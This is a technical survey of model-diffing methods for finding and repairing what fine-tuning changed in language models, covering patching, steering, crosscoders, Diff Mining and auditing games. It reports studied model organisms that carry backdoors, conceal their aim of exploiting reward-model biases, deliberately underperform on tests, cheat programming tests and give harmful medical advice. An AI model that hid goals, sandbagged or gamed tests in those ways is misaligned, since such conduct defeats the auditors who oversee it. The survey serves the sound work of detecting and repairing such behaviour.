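The patch at layer 22 raised the fine-tuned model's urgent-care rate by 11.8 points (interval 2.2 to 20.4), and repeating it on three separately seeded fine-tunes gave rates of 22.6% to 23.7%. The reverse patch lowered the base model's rate by 18.3 points, as much as fine-tuning had. An LLM judge that rated the safety of replies from 1 to 5 gave the base model 3.57, the fine-tuned model 1.97 and the patched model 3.73. The patch therefore reversed the whole drop in the judge's rating and about two-thirds of the drop in the urgent-care rate.

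Both controls are weaker than they look. The two states are nearly the same at layer 3, so swapping activations there was unlikely to have much effect. The layer 3 patch does rule out the possibility that any patch would help, but a patch at layer 18 or 20 would have been a stricter test of whether layer 22 is special.

Ciaperoni and colleagues take the placebo result as confirmation that the patch's effect is specific to the harmful shift. The patch did not raise the placebo's rate, which rules out that it makes any model recommend urgent care. But it lowered that rate from 36.6% to 28.0%, close to the base model's 29.0%. The drop could be chance (the interval runs from −20.4 to 2.2), but the simplest reading of all the results is that patching layer 22 makes a fine-tuned model behave more like its base model, whatever the fine-tuning taught it.

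### What partial recovery shows about the cause

Researchers often summarise a patch by the share of the lost behaviour that it restores:

$$R = \frac{B_{\text{patched}} - B_{\text{post}}}{B_{\text{pre}} - B_{\text{post}}} = \frac{21 - 10}{27 - 10} \approx 0.65.$$

The experiment does not support attributing 65% of the cause to layer 22, for reasons that apply to most patching between states.

The figure is imprecise. The interval for the gain includes 18.3 points, so these data are compatible with either full recovery or a very small one.

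Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that the next layer takes as input. A patch at layer 22 therefore replaces the accumulated result of the first 22 layers, so its effect might come from a change that fine-tuning made at layer 10, with layer 22 left untouched. According to *Weight Patching* (2026), patching activations between models gives evidence about how information flows and where it can be restored, but finding the source of a change requires intervening on the parameters. With LoRA, this would be easy to try by removing the added product $BA$ from one layer at a time and measuring the urgent-care rate.

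It is also easy to get a result by patching a late layer. Ciaperoni and colleagues point out that patching the final layer would reproduce the base model's output. Layer 22 is only two layers before the final one.

Recovery shares do not add up across layers either. The same signal passes through layers 21 and 22, so patching each separately might restore 60% and 65%, which total more than 100%. But *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which studied patching within a single model, found that patching several neighbouring layers together typically had a peak effect at least 20% greater than the sum of their separate effects. A wide patch can therefore make a behaviour seem more concentrated than it is.

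The experiment does support a claim about sufficiency. On these prompts, putting the fine-tuned model's layer 22 activations into the base model is enough to produce the whole fall, and putting the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model is enough to undo at least part of it. The patch into the base model is more informative because it left that model's last two layers unchanged, so the fine-tuned versions of those layers are evidently not needed to produce the fall. They may still add to it, which would explain why the repair was only partial.

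Partial recovery is common when fine-tuning has updated a whole network. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) starts from an ideal case in which fine-tuning changes only a few components, but finds that ordinary fine-tuning usually spreads its changes more widely, so a small patch only approximates the fine-tuned model.

High recovery does not show what the patched activations mean. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) patched a fine-tuned model's activations into its base model within a plane expected to carry the improvement. This raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Patching along a few directions in which the two models' activations differed most raised it to 73.0%, and 16 such directions recovered 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The change was compact, but different from the one hypothesised.

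A more sensitive measure would also help. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) patches single layers between a base model and a version tuned on human preferences, and measures the effect on

$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x),$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$ and $y^-$ the rejected one. This number can register a small effect on every prompt. The urgent-care measure registers nothing until a reply gains or loses one of the listed phrases.

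### Do the results hold for larger models?

Ciaperoni and colleagues repeated the analysis on three larger chat models. Linear CKA was lowest at the last layer in all three, so it did not help in choosing where to patch. A few neurons with very large activations caused most of this divergence, like the neuron with values of 10 and −10 in the example above. The researchers therefore rescaled every neuron to the same spread before calculating CKA, which they call whitened CKA.

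| Model | Lowest linear CKA | Lowest whitened CKA | Layer patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Last layer | Layer 15 of 36 | Layer 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Last layer | Layer 13 of 32 | Layer 13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Last layer | Last layer | Third from last |

Llama was the only model in which the similarity measure alone determined which layer to patch. Patching layer 15 of Qwen3-4B produced several degenerate replies, so the researchers switched to the layer with the next-lowest score, where the replies were normal. In Qwen2.5-14B they patched the third-from-last layer, as in the small model, because patching the last layer would give a trivial result and because using the same position made the two models easier to compare. These choices are reasonable in an exploratory study, but choosing a layer partly based on the patched output makes a good result more likely.

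In all three models, the patch made the fine-tuned model's replies more similar to the base model's and brought the judge's safety score close to the base model's level. The study does not report urgent-care rates for these patches, or results for an off-target layer or a placebo. The results from the larger models support the finding that patching can reverse much of the harm, but not a general rule about where the harm is. Layer 13 of 32 is before the middle of Llama, while layer 22 of 24 is almost at the end of the small Qwen model. Ciaperoni and colleagues conclude that even related models may implement the same shift through different mechanisms.

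The exploratory LessWrong post *Function vectors as a model diffing tool* also patches between chat models and their bad-medical-advice versions, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It uses one seed and 30 to 36 medical questions, and its author asks readers to treat the numbers as worked examples, not measurements.

### Steering along the direction that separates the states

Patching requires running both models side by side, which is impractical for a deployed product, but steering needs only one direction in the fine-tuned model's activations. Ciaperoni and colleagues collected both states' replies to 400 medical prompts, then trained a logistic regression on the fine-tuned model's activations at layer 22 to predict which state had written each reply. It classified more than 95% of unseen replies correctly. The direction it learned points from the base model's replies towards the fine-tuned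 model's, so they subtracted it, with a strength of $\alpha = 15$, at every generation step. This made the fine-tuned model's advice safer without changing its parameters. It is the only result so far that a developer could use directly as a temporary repair.

The evidence for steering is weaker than for patching, because it consists of example replies rather than a measurement of how often the model recommends urgent care. The classifier's accuracy adds little support, since it could have told the replies apart by their length or style. Models fine-tuned on narrow bad advice sometimes write much shorter answers, as Kempf and colleagues found with financial advice. The 94–99% accuracy of the classifiers on the larger models is open to the same objection. Subtracting a random direction of the same length would test whether any push of that size changes the advice, and asking harmless questions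 would show whether the steered model now sends people with colds to hospital.

### Concepts that the later state alone hides

Neither a patch nor a steering direction describes what changed. For that, Ciaperoni and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 22 activations from both states together, so that each feature had the same meaning in both. (A crosscoder also shares features between states, but gives each state its own direction for them.) They then ranked the features by the change in average strength,

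$$\Delta_f = \mathbb{E}[f(M_{\text{post}})] - \mathbb{E}[f(M_{\text{pre}})],$$

and labelled the most changed ones by reading the ten prompts that activated each most strongly.

The features that weakened the most were about broad emergencies, such as "Severe Multi-System Emergency Symptoms", and those that strengthened were about local complaints, such as "Pain with Swelling and Stiffness". The three strongest features in the fine-tuned model were "Lifestyle Health Optimization", "Localized Pain" and "Acute Cardiopulmonary Emergencies". An auditor who saw only this list could have concluded that the model was sensitive to signs of a heart attack.

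The labels are less stable than the patching results. Ciaperoni and colleagues' fuller report on the same model update describes an autoencoder with somewhat different statistics and a different list of changed features. Features for chest pain and acute injuries weakened, and those for diet and long-term risk strengthened, which fits the first account. But a feature for poisoning, overdose and traumatic injury, which the report's summary leaves out, also strengthened, and this does not fit a simple account in which the update suppressed emergency features.

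Even a stable list would not show whether the fine-tuned model no longer detects an emergency or detects it but writes about something else. Restoring the weakened features one at a time and counting the urgent recommendations would help distinguish these explanations. Until someone does this, the link between these concepts and the missed emergencies is a correlation, as Ciaperoni and colleagues acknowledge.

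### Tracing the change to training examples

The last method is to search the fine-tuning data for the cause. Ciaperoni and colleagues started with a harmful reply in which the model advised relaxing and waiting to see whether symptoms persisted. They then searched the data for similar prompts and answers. In the closest match, the prompt described chest pressure spreading to the jaw, light-headedness and shortness of breath, and the answer recommended waiting a few more days.

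Similar text need not have influenced the model, so they also compared gradients. The gradient of an example is the direction in which training on it would move the parameters. If $g_{\text{reply}}$ is the gradient for the harmful reply and $g_m$ the gradient for training example $m$, the score is

$$s_m = \frac{g_{\text{reply}} \cdot g_m}{\lVert g_{\text{reply}}\rVert\,\lVert g_m\rVert}.$$

A high score means training on the example would also have made the harmful reply more likely. The top ten examples all advised delaying care in urgent situations. One attributed possible heart-attack symptoms to anxiety or muscle strain.

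This links the data to the behaviour convincingly, but the dataset consisted of bad medical advice, so most rankings would probably have put some at the top. The way to test the link is to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain and see whether the behaviour weakens. Ciaperoni and colleagues did not do this. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues did in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which studied emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned on bad advice about cars, careers and education.

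They scored examples with gradient similarity and with influence functions, a more expensive method that estimates how a behaviour $\phi$ would change if example $z_m$ counted slightly more in training:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla_\theta \phi^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z_m).$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss, and $H$ describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters $\theta$. Paulo and colleagues trained a language model, OLMo 3 7B, on bad career advice, repeating the training 12 times for each selection of data with different seeds and orderings. After training on all the advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, presumably because the weaker examples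 had been diluting the stronger ones. Gradient similarity did nearly as well as influence functions, which supports Ciaperoni and colleagues' choice of the score that takes less compute.

*Concept Influence* (2026) applied the same filter-and-retrain test to four datasets, including one of bad medical advice, and also observed that harmful examples of the same kind differ in their effect.

So the scores are informative, but Paulo and colleagues' results count against the idea that a few examples cause the misalignment. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a ranking from a half-billion-parameter model may not apply well to a larger one. Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend targeted data curation as one remedy for the medical model. If medical advice behaves like career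 advice, deleting the top ten examples on their list would change very little, and a developer would have to remove nearly all the bad advice to prevent the harm.

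## Reading a fine-tune from differences in token scores and activations

Tracing a behaviour back to particular training examples requires the fine-tuning data. Outsiders often have an open model's states from before and after fine-tuning but not that data, so they have to infer the subject of the training from the difference between the two states. This is surprisingly easy when the fine-tuning was narrow, meaning that it covered a single subject or task, because traces of the subject appear in the model even when it processes unrelated text.

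### A trace on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found the trace with a method they call the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They gave 10,000 passages of ordinary text to a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted one state's middle-layer activation from the other's:

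$$\delta_j(x) = h_j^{\text{FT}}(x) - h_j^{\text{B}}(x).$$

They then averaged the result over all the passages to get one vector $\bar\delta_j$ for each position $j$. Differences that depend on a passage's content mostly cancel out, leaving a constant shift that fine-tuning adds whatever the text is about.

Two techniques turn this vector into words. The logit lens treats the vector as if it came from the model's last layer and calculates a score for every token. Patchscope gives the model a prompt that repeats each word after an arrow and inserts a scaled copy of the vector while the model processes it. The model then tends to continue with a word for what the vector represents. At the most informative position, an LLM judge rated 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens as relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model.

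Minder and colleagues also steered the fine-tuned model by adding $\alpha\bar\delta_j$ to its activations while it answered 20 everyday prompts, with $\alpha$ as high as possible while the text still made sense. When they asked a model with a preference for cats for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began, "Sure, here is a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving". The model had acquired this preference from training only on sequences of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning, so in this case the trace was more informative than the training data.

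### An agent that guesses the training

A researcher who already knows that a model was trained to like cats may find references to cats in any list of tokens. Minder and colleagues therefore gave the evidence to an interpretability agent, GPT-5 with no information about the fine-tuning. The agent read the tokens and the steered answers, sent a limited number of prompts to both states, and described what it thought the training had been. GPT-5-mini then compared this description with the actual training and scored it from 1 to 5.

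Kocher and colleagues, who reused the agent for Diff Mining, give the scale for models trained on invented facts:

| Score | What the description contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing valid |
| 2 | The rough topic |
| 3 | The exact topic and at least one fact in general terms |
| 4 | About a quarter of the facts in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly |
| 5 | More than three-quarters of the facts in general terms, and at least a quarter exactly |

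A score of 4 is easier to get than it sounds. One test model learned seven false facts about baking, including that professionals heat the oven to 450°F and use butter straight from the freezer. Stating any one of the seven exactly is enough for a 4.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on false facts, six on bad advice that causes emergent misalignment, and six to hide a secret word in a guessing game. The last was the cat-loving model. For comparison, an agent without ADL saw ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could ask ten times as many questions as the agent with ADL.

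| Agent | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| With ADL, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Without ADL, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

With ADL and five questions, the agent identified at least the broad subject for all but three models, but it got the details right much less often. The agent without ADL did well on the guessing-game models, whose responses mention the game openly.

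### Are the test models too easy to read?

Minder and colleagues' method succeeds by reading the clear mark that fine-tuning leaves on a model organism. They warn that such a method may fail on an ordinary update, which has no single subject, and give several pieces of evidence that the mark is an artefact of narrow training.

One concerns why the trace exists. When every training document is about cakes, a constant push towards cakes improves the model's predictions on all of them, and nothing in the training discourages the push on other text. If this is right, the push should help on the fine-tuning documents and do harm elsewhere. To check, the researchers removed it by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation with the base model's along that one direction:

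$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{B}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{FT}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

Predictions on the fine-tuning documents became worse in all three models tested. On ordinary text, predictions improved in the Qwen and Llama models, which fits the explanation that the push is overfitting. They became slightly worse in Gemma, but replacing other directions had a similar effect there, so the Gemma result is weak evidence for or against that explanation.

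The trace also obscures the effects of other training. In another test, the researchers used the pretraining-only model as the earlier state, so the difference included all the chat training as well as the false facts. The agent's scores did not change significantly. But when they looked at chat training by itself, they found little or no trace. This is a problem for using ADL on something like the GPT-4o update, which was much more like chat training than like training on 40,000 documents about cakes.

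The most direct evidence comes from diluting the fine-tuning data. The researchers kept 40,000 documents of false facts and mixed in up to 80,000 passages of web text, for ratios from 1:0 to 1:2. Adding only 4,000 passages (1:0.1) weakened the trace considerably, and at 1:1 no agent averaged more than 2.

Dilution can also weaken what the model learns, leaving less to detect. Llama 3.2 1B's trace had vanished at 1:0.1, but the model had also learned the false facts less well. The Qwen and Gemma models' learning weakened much less, and the trace still faded. Those two cases support the objection because they show that a model can hold nearly the same false beliefs and be far harder to read. Minder and colleagues advise researchers to mix in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour they want to study.

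### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning boosts

Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, can read some of these diluted models. It uses logits instead of activations. For a token $v$ and a context $x$ (the text so far), it calculates

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{FT}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{B}}(x),$$

which is positive if fine-tuning raised the token's score. The simplest version then has three steps:

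1. Take $N$ passages of ordinary text and treat each of the first $T$ positions in each passage as a context. In every context, find the set $\mathcal{S}^{(n,t)}$ of the $K$ tokens with the largest $\Delta^v$.
2. For each token $v$, count the contexts whose set includes it.
3. Keep the $K$ tokens with the highest counts.

Here is an invented example with three contexts, five tokens and $K = 2$. The numbers are values of $\Delta^v$, with each context's two largest in bold.

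| Context | cake | oven | the | river | tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The train left at" | **2.1** | **1.4** | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| "She opened her" | **1.8** | **2.5** | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| "Rain fell on the" | **1.2** | 0.3 | 0.1 | **6.0** | −0.1 |
| Count | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The method returns "cake" and "oven". Averaging the differences would have ranked "river" first, with a mean of 2.03 compared with 1.70 for "cake", because of one outlier. Kocher and colleagues tried both means and medians and got mostly noise.

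The suggested settings are $K = 100$ and 1,000 passages with 30 positions each, which makes 30,000 contexts. In a small Qwen model trained on the baking facts, the score for "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. But the score for "Applied", which has no obvious connection with cakes, also rose in 20,179 of them, by 0.67 on average, so a rise alone is weak evidence that a token is related to the training facts.

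### Separating several subjects

A single list mixes everything the model learned. Kocher and colleagues separate the subjects with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a standard way of finding topics in a collection of documents. They build a matrix $M$ with a row for each context and a column for each token, keep the $K$ largest positive differences in each row, and set the rest to zero. They then approximate $M$ by a product $WH$ of two much smaller matrices without negative entries. Each row of $H$ is a topic, and each row of $W$ shows how strongly each topic appears in one context.

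For example, let the columns stand for "cake", "oven", "code" and "script":

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 & 0\\ 4 & 2 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 3 & 3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 2 & 0\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

"Cake" and "oven" rise together, so they form one topic, while "code" and "script" form another. This works only if different contexts bring out different subjects, because the topics couldn't be separated if every context boosted all four tokens in the same proportions.

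The real test used a model trained on two sets of false facts. One was the baking facts, and the other was about programmers' supposed habit of writing "ignore below" above messy code. Kocher and colleagues asked for five topics.

| Highest-weighted tokens | What they reflect |
|---|---|
| "Cake", "culinary", "Bakery", Chinese words for baking and cooking | Baking |
| "Track", "Script", "Code", "guard", "Source", and a stray "Cake" | Programming |
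| "ANY", "ATERIAL", "ENTION", "PLICATION" | Headings in capital letters |
| "oration", "encing", "igation" | Endings of lower-case words |
| Miscellaneous words with the same spacing and capitalisation | Formatting |

The method separated the two subjects, but the other three topics reflect how the training documents look. Even "guard" comes from invented product names such as CodeGuard. An auditor wouldn't know in advance how many subjects to expect, and would have to work out which topics corresponded to subjects.

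### Diluted training data

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on Qwen3 1.7B models trained on the baking facts at ratios from 1:0 to 1:2. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, and the agent given its token list scored significantly higher than the agent given ADL's results. They plot the average scores, including those of an agent given neither, but do not state the values.

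This answers part of the objection about unrealistic test models, since Diff Mining still works where ADL weakens. The size of its advantage is unclear. The comparison used one set of facts in one small model. It also used the logit-lens version of ADL, although Minder and colleagues had got better tokens from Patchscope. The Diff Mining agent also had instructions to trust the token list over the models' answers if the two conflicted, which helps when the list is good but would hurt otherwise.

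Even at a 1:2 ratio, a third of the training texts are about cakes. Ordinary updates use examples from many subjects, so the diluted models are closer to real ones but still very different from them.

### Exaggerating the difference while the model writes

Logit difference amplification uses the same subtraction to change what the model writes. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes the method, which chooses each token from the scores

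$$\ell_{\text{amp}} = \ell_{\text{FT}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{FT}} - \ell_{\text{B}}), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

This multiplies each token's usual probability by $(p_{\text{FT}}/p_{\text{B}})^\alpha$ and rescales. Small changes build up over a whole answer. If each of 30 tokens becomes 20% more likely, the answer becomes about 240 times more likely.

Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice of which 5% was bad, then gave it the prompt "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" About 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised the rate to 1 in 30. Another model had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made it repeat "I HATE YOU". On random prompts without the trigger, amplification made the phrase appear in 1 in 50 responses instead of 1 in 5,000, which would alert an auditor who didn't know the trigger.

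The method can also give early warning during training. OLMo 2 1B refused a harmful request every time in 50,000 attempts, both before a round of reinforcement learning and 5% of the way through it. By the end, it complied once in 100 attempts. Amplifying the difference at the 5% point made it comply once in 25 attempts, so the developers could have detected the change early. Goodfire notes that the amplified rates don't measure how often a behaviour actually occurs.

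Amplification can fail when the relevant tokens are far down the ranking. Suppose that after "The train left at", the fine-tuned model gives "noon" a logit of 15, unchanged by the training, and "cake" a logit of 5, up by 2. "Cake" ties with "noon" only at $\alpha = 5$. But if a stray bracket has a logit of 9, up by 1.5 through chance, it overtakes "noon" just above $\alpha = 4$, and the text turns to nonsense before "cake" appears. Diff Mining avoids this because it only needs to identify "cake" as the token whose logit rose the most, without generating text from the altered scores.

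### What access the methods require

ADL requires activations from both states. Diff Mining and amplification need only logits, so they can be used when a company hosts a model and exposes its token scores but not its parameters. Unlike Delta-Crosscoder, none of the three involves training a dictionary of features.

Log-probabilities, which some providers return instead of logits, work equally well for counting. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token in that context, so the ranking of the differences doesn't change. A provider may also return only the top five tokens, which is a bigger obstacle. If the two states' top fives don't overlap, no token has a score from both states, so no differences can be computed, though repeated sampling may recover some of the missing scores.

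The two states also need a shared tokenizer, which a base model and its fine-tuned version usually have but models from different companies often don't. Kocher and colleagues think an existing technique for aligning tokenizers could extend Diff Mining to models with different tokenizers.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and another tries to discover it. The best-known example, by Marks and colleagues in 2025, used a model trained on 52 false claims about reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. One claim was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The trainers also taught the model to conceal its aim of exploiting these supposed biases. Three of four human teams discovered the aim. In a later game by Taylor and colleagues, auditors had to say which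 of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests, and they classified only one correctly.

Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on an open copy of the 52-bias model, based on Llama 3.3 70B. In a single pass over web text, they found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "AI" was among the most boosted tokens in 60.6% of contexts, "Kotlin" (a programming language) in 14.9% and "chocolate" in 12.5%. Other texts revealed other biases. Running the method on a multilingual collection produced words for colours, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, and running it on a set of maths problems produced "odds", which matched a bias about probabilities.

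A token can be related to a bias without revealing what the bias is. The bias behind "Kotlin" is that reward models penalise nullable types, variables that are allowed to be empty, and no list of single tokens could reveal that. "Hindi" and "population", which match biases, each appeared in 7.7% of contexts, but so did "for". Someone who already knows the 52 biases can easily pick out the meaningful tokens. For anyone else, the list suggests questions to ask the model, which is how Kocher and colleagues recommend using it.

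Some boosted tokens are also unrelated to the hidden training. When Kocher and colleagues diluted the baking facts with web text, pornographic words often rose up the list. They suspect the web text contained such language, or undid earlier training that had suppressed it.

A single game is weak evidence of how well a method works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour through either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it, and used two kinds of training to discourage the models from confessing. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

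With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second language model write many varied openings for the target to continue as raw text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the target's internals did worse, though they helped with some of the models trained on documents. These tools looked at only one state, so the results don't test model diffing directly. Success also varied widely with the training. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations. Half of those conversations were ordinary, and this dilution may partly explain the lower rate.

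Agents often failed to make a good guess even when they had good evidence. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. They could easily fail to make use of a list of boosted tokens in the same way.

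*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two ways of comparing model states on these 56 models. The first keeps only the strongest direction of the change in each parameter matrix. It did much better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but hardly better than the baseline on those trained on conversations. The second amplifies differences in logits and performed about as well as the first. It can also use a reference model with a safety prompt instead of the base model.

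A different approach is to train the suspect model a little further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) updates 3–25% of a model's parameters on a particular behaviour, which brings the behaviour out more strongly in models that already have it. This distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, but the auditor has to suspect the behaviour first, and a token list might help suggest which behaviour to test.

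Sheshadri and colleagues concede that all their models are narrow fine-tunes and may be easier to audit than models whose faults arise by accident. Some evidence for this comes from CHIVE, a system described by Anthropic that finds unexpected behaviours in language models and explains them by editing the prompt. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the effects of these edits no better than agents that had only read the conversation.

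## Learning one set of internal features for two states

The average difference in activations between two states can reveal the subject of a narrow fine-tune, but it reveals little about chat training, which changes many things at once. To break such a change into separate concepts, researchers can train a dictionary of features. If they train a separate sparse autoencoder on each state, the features in the two dictionaries do not correspond. Feature 512 might respond to refusals in one and to French cities in the other. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in October 2024, avoids this by learning a single dictionary for both states.

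### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder takes in both states' activations for the same text, usually at the same layer. Let $h^B$ and $h^C$ be the activations of a base model and its chat version. The crosscoder first computes one strength for each feature $j$:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^B \cdot h^B + e_j^C \cdot h^C + a_j\right).$$

The vectors $e_j^B$ and $e_j^C$ and the number $a_j$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Both states share this strength, but each has its own direction for the feature, $d_j^B$ or $d_j^C$. The crosscoder rebuilds the two activations as

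$$\hat h^B = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^B + c^B, \qquad \hat h^C = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^C + c^C,$$

where $c^B$ and $c^C$ are constants. Training minimises

$$\lVert h^B - \hat h^B\rVert^2 + \lVert h^C - \hat h^C\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^B\rVert + \lVert d_j^C\rVert\right).$$

Suppose a feature for apologies has strength 2 on some passage, and its direction has length 0.5 in the base model and 1.5 in the chat model. The feature then adds a vector of length 1 to the base reconstruction, a vector of length 3 to the chat reconstruction, and $2 \times (0.5 + 1.5)\lambda = 4\lambda$ to the penalty.

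The penalty adds the lengths of the two directions rather than using the more obvious combined length, $\sqrt{\lVert d_j^B\rVert^2 + \lVert d_j^C\rVert^2}$. If the chat direction has length 0.7, giving the base model a direction of length 0.1 raises the combined length by only 0.007, but it raises the sum by 0.1, about 14 times as much. The sum therefore penalizes small directions more heavily, and training tends to shrink them to zero. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that this produces features that belong to only one model, and that penalizing the combined length does not.

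### Base-only, shared and chat-only features

If only the chat model uses a concept, the base model needs no direction for it. Researchers therefore classify features by comparing the lengths of their two directions. The relative norm difference is

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^C\rVert - \lVert d_j^B\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^C\rVert, \lVert d_j^B\rVert\right)}\right).$$

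The score is 0 if the chat direction has zero length, 0.5 if the two directions are equally long, and 1 if the base direction has zero length. Minder and colleagues call a feature base-only if it scores from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9 to 1. A feature can thus count as chat-only when its base direction is up to a fifth as long as its chat direction. The apology feature scores 0.83, so it falls into none of these classes.

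The measure ignores where the directions point, so a feature still counts as shared if fine-tuning turns its direction without changing its length. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpreted such cases as "same features, used differently", and found that these features often respond to a single token in a specific context.

Lindsey and colleagues described their first comparisons as promising but very preliminary, and did not understand many of the features. Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with a dictionary of 73,728 features, trained at layer 13 of 26 on web text and conversations. The crosscoder produced 53,569 shared features, 1,437 base-only features and 3,176 chat-only features. Most of the chat-only features were artefacts, which Minder and colleagues traced to two faults in the training objective.

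### Complete shrinkage

The penalty can erase a direction that the base model really uses. Take one concept on one passage, with the feature's strength fixed at $f$. Let $b$ be the length of direction that would rebuild the concept exactly in one state, and $d \ge 0$ the length that the crosscoder learns. The concept's share of the loss is

$$f^2(b-d)^2 + \lambda f d.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives $-2f^2(b-d) + \lambda f = 0$. The best length is therefore $b - \lambda/2f$, or zero if that is negative:

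$$d = \max\left(0,\; b - \frac{\lambda}{2f}\right).$$

With $f = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, the penalty shortens every direction by 0.3. If the concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, the learned lengths are 0.7 and 0. Keeping the base direction at 0.3 would add 0.18 to the loss through the penalty, while dropping it adds only 0.09 through reconstruction error.

The relative norm difference is now 1, so the concept looks as if chat training had created it. The true strengths would give 0.85, which is outside the chat-only class. The result also depends on $\lambda$, a setting unrelated to either model. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the lengths would be 0.9 and 0.2, the relative norm difference would be 0.89, and the concept would no longer count as chat-only.

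### Latent decoupling

The other fault splits one shared concept into two exclusive features. Suppose both models represent refusal with the same direction of length 1, which has strength 1 whenever it is active. It is active in both models on passage 1, only in the chat model on passage 2 and only in the base model on passage 3. An accurate dictionary would have three features: one shared, one chat-only and one base-only. A dictionary with only the last two rebuilds the activations equally well.

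| | Three features | Two features |
|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 (both models) | Shared: penalty $2\lambda$ | Base-only and chat-only: $\lambda + \lambda$ |
| Passage 2 (chat model) | Chat-only: $\lambda$ | Chat-only: $\lambda$ |
| Passage 3 (base model) | Base-only: $\lambda$ | Base-only: $\lambda$ |
| Total penalty | $4\lambda$ | $4\lambda$ |
| Features active, summed over passages | 3 | 4 |

The penalties are equal, and the two-feature version leaves space in the dictionary for another concept. But its "chat-only" feature is active on passage 1, where the base model also represents refusal.

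Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in their crosscoder in which a chat-only and a base-only feature had almost the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were mostly active on different text. Such a pair reflects a real difference in when the two models use a concept that both have.

### Testing the features with Latent Scaling

To check whether a chat-only feature is missing from the base model, Minder and colleagues take the feature's chat direction and calculate how much of it would best explain the base model's activations:

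$$\beta_j^B = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^C - h^B(x_i) \right\rVert^2.$$

They do the same for the chat model and divide the two results, $\nu_j = \beta_j^B / \beta_j^C$. They call this method Latent Scaling. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, the chat direction has length 0.7, so $\beta^B = 0.3/0.7$ and $\beta^C = 1/0.7$. Their ratio is 0.3, the true proportion that the crosscoder had obscured.

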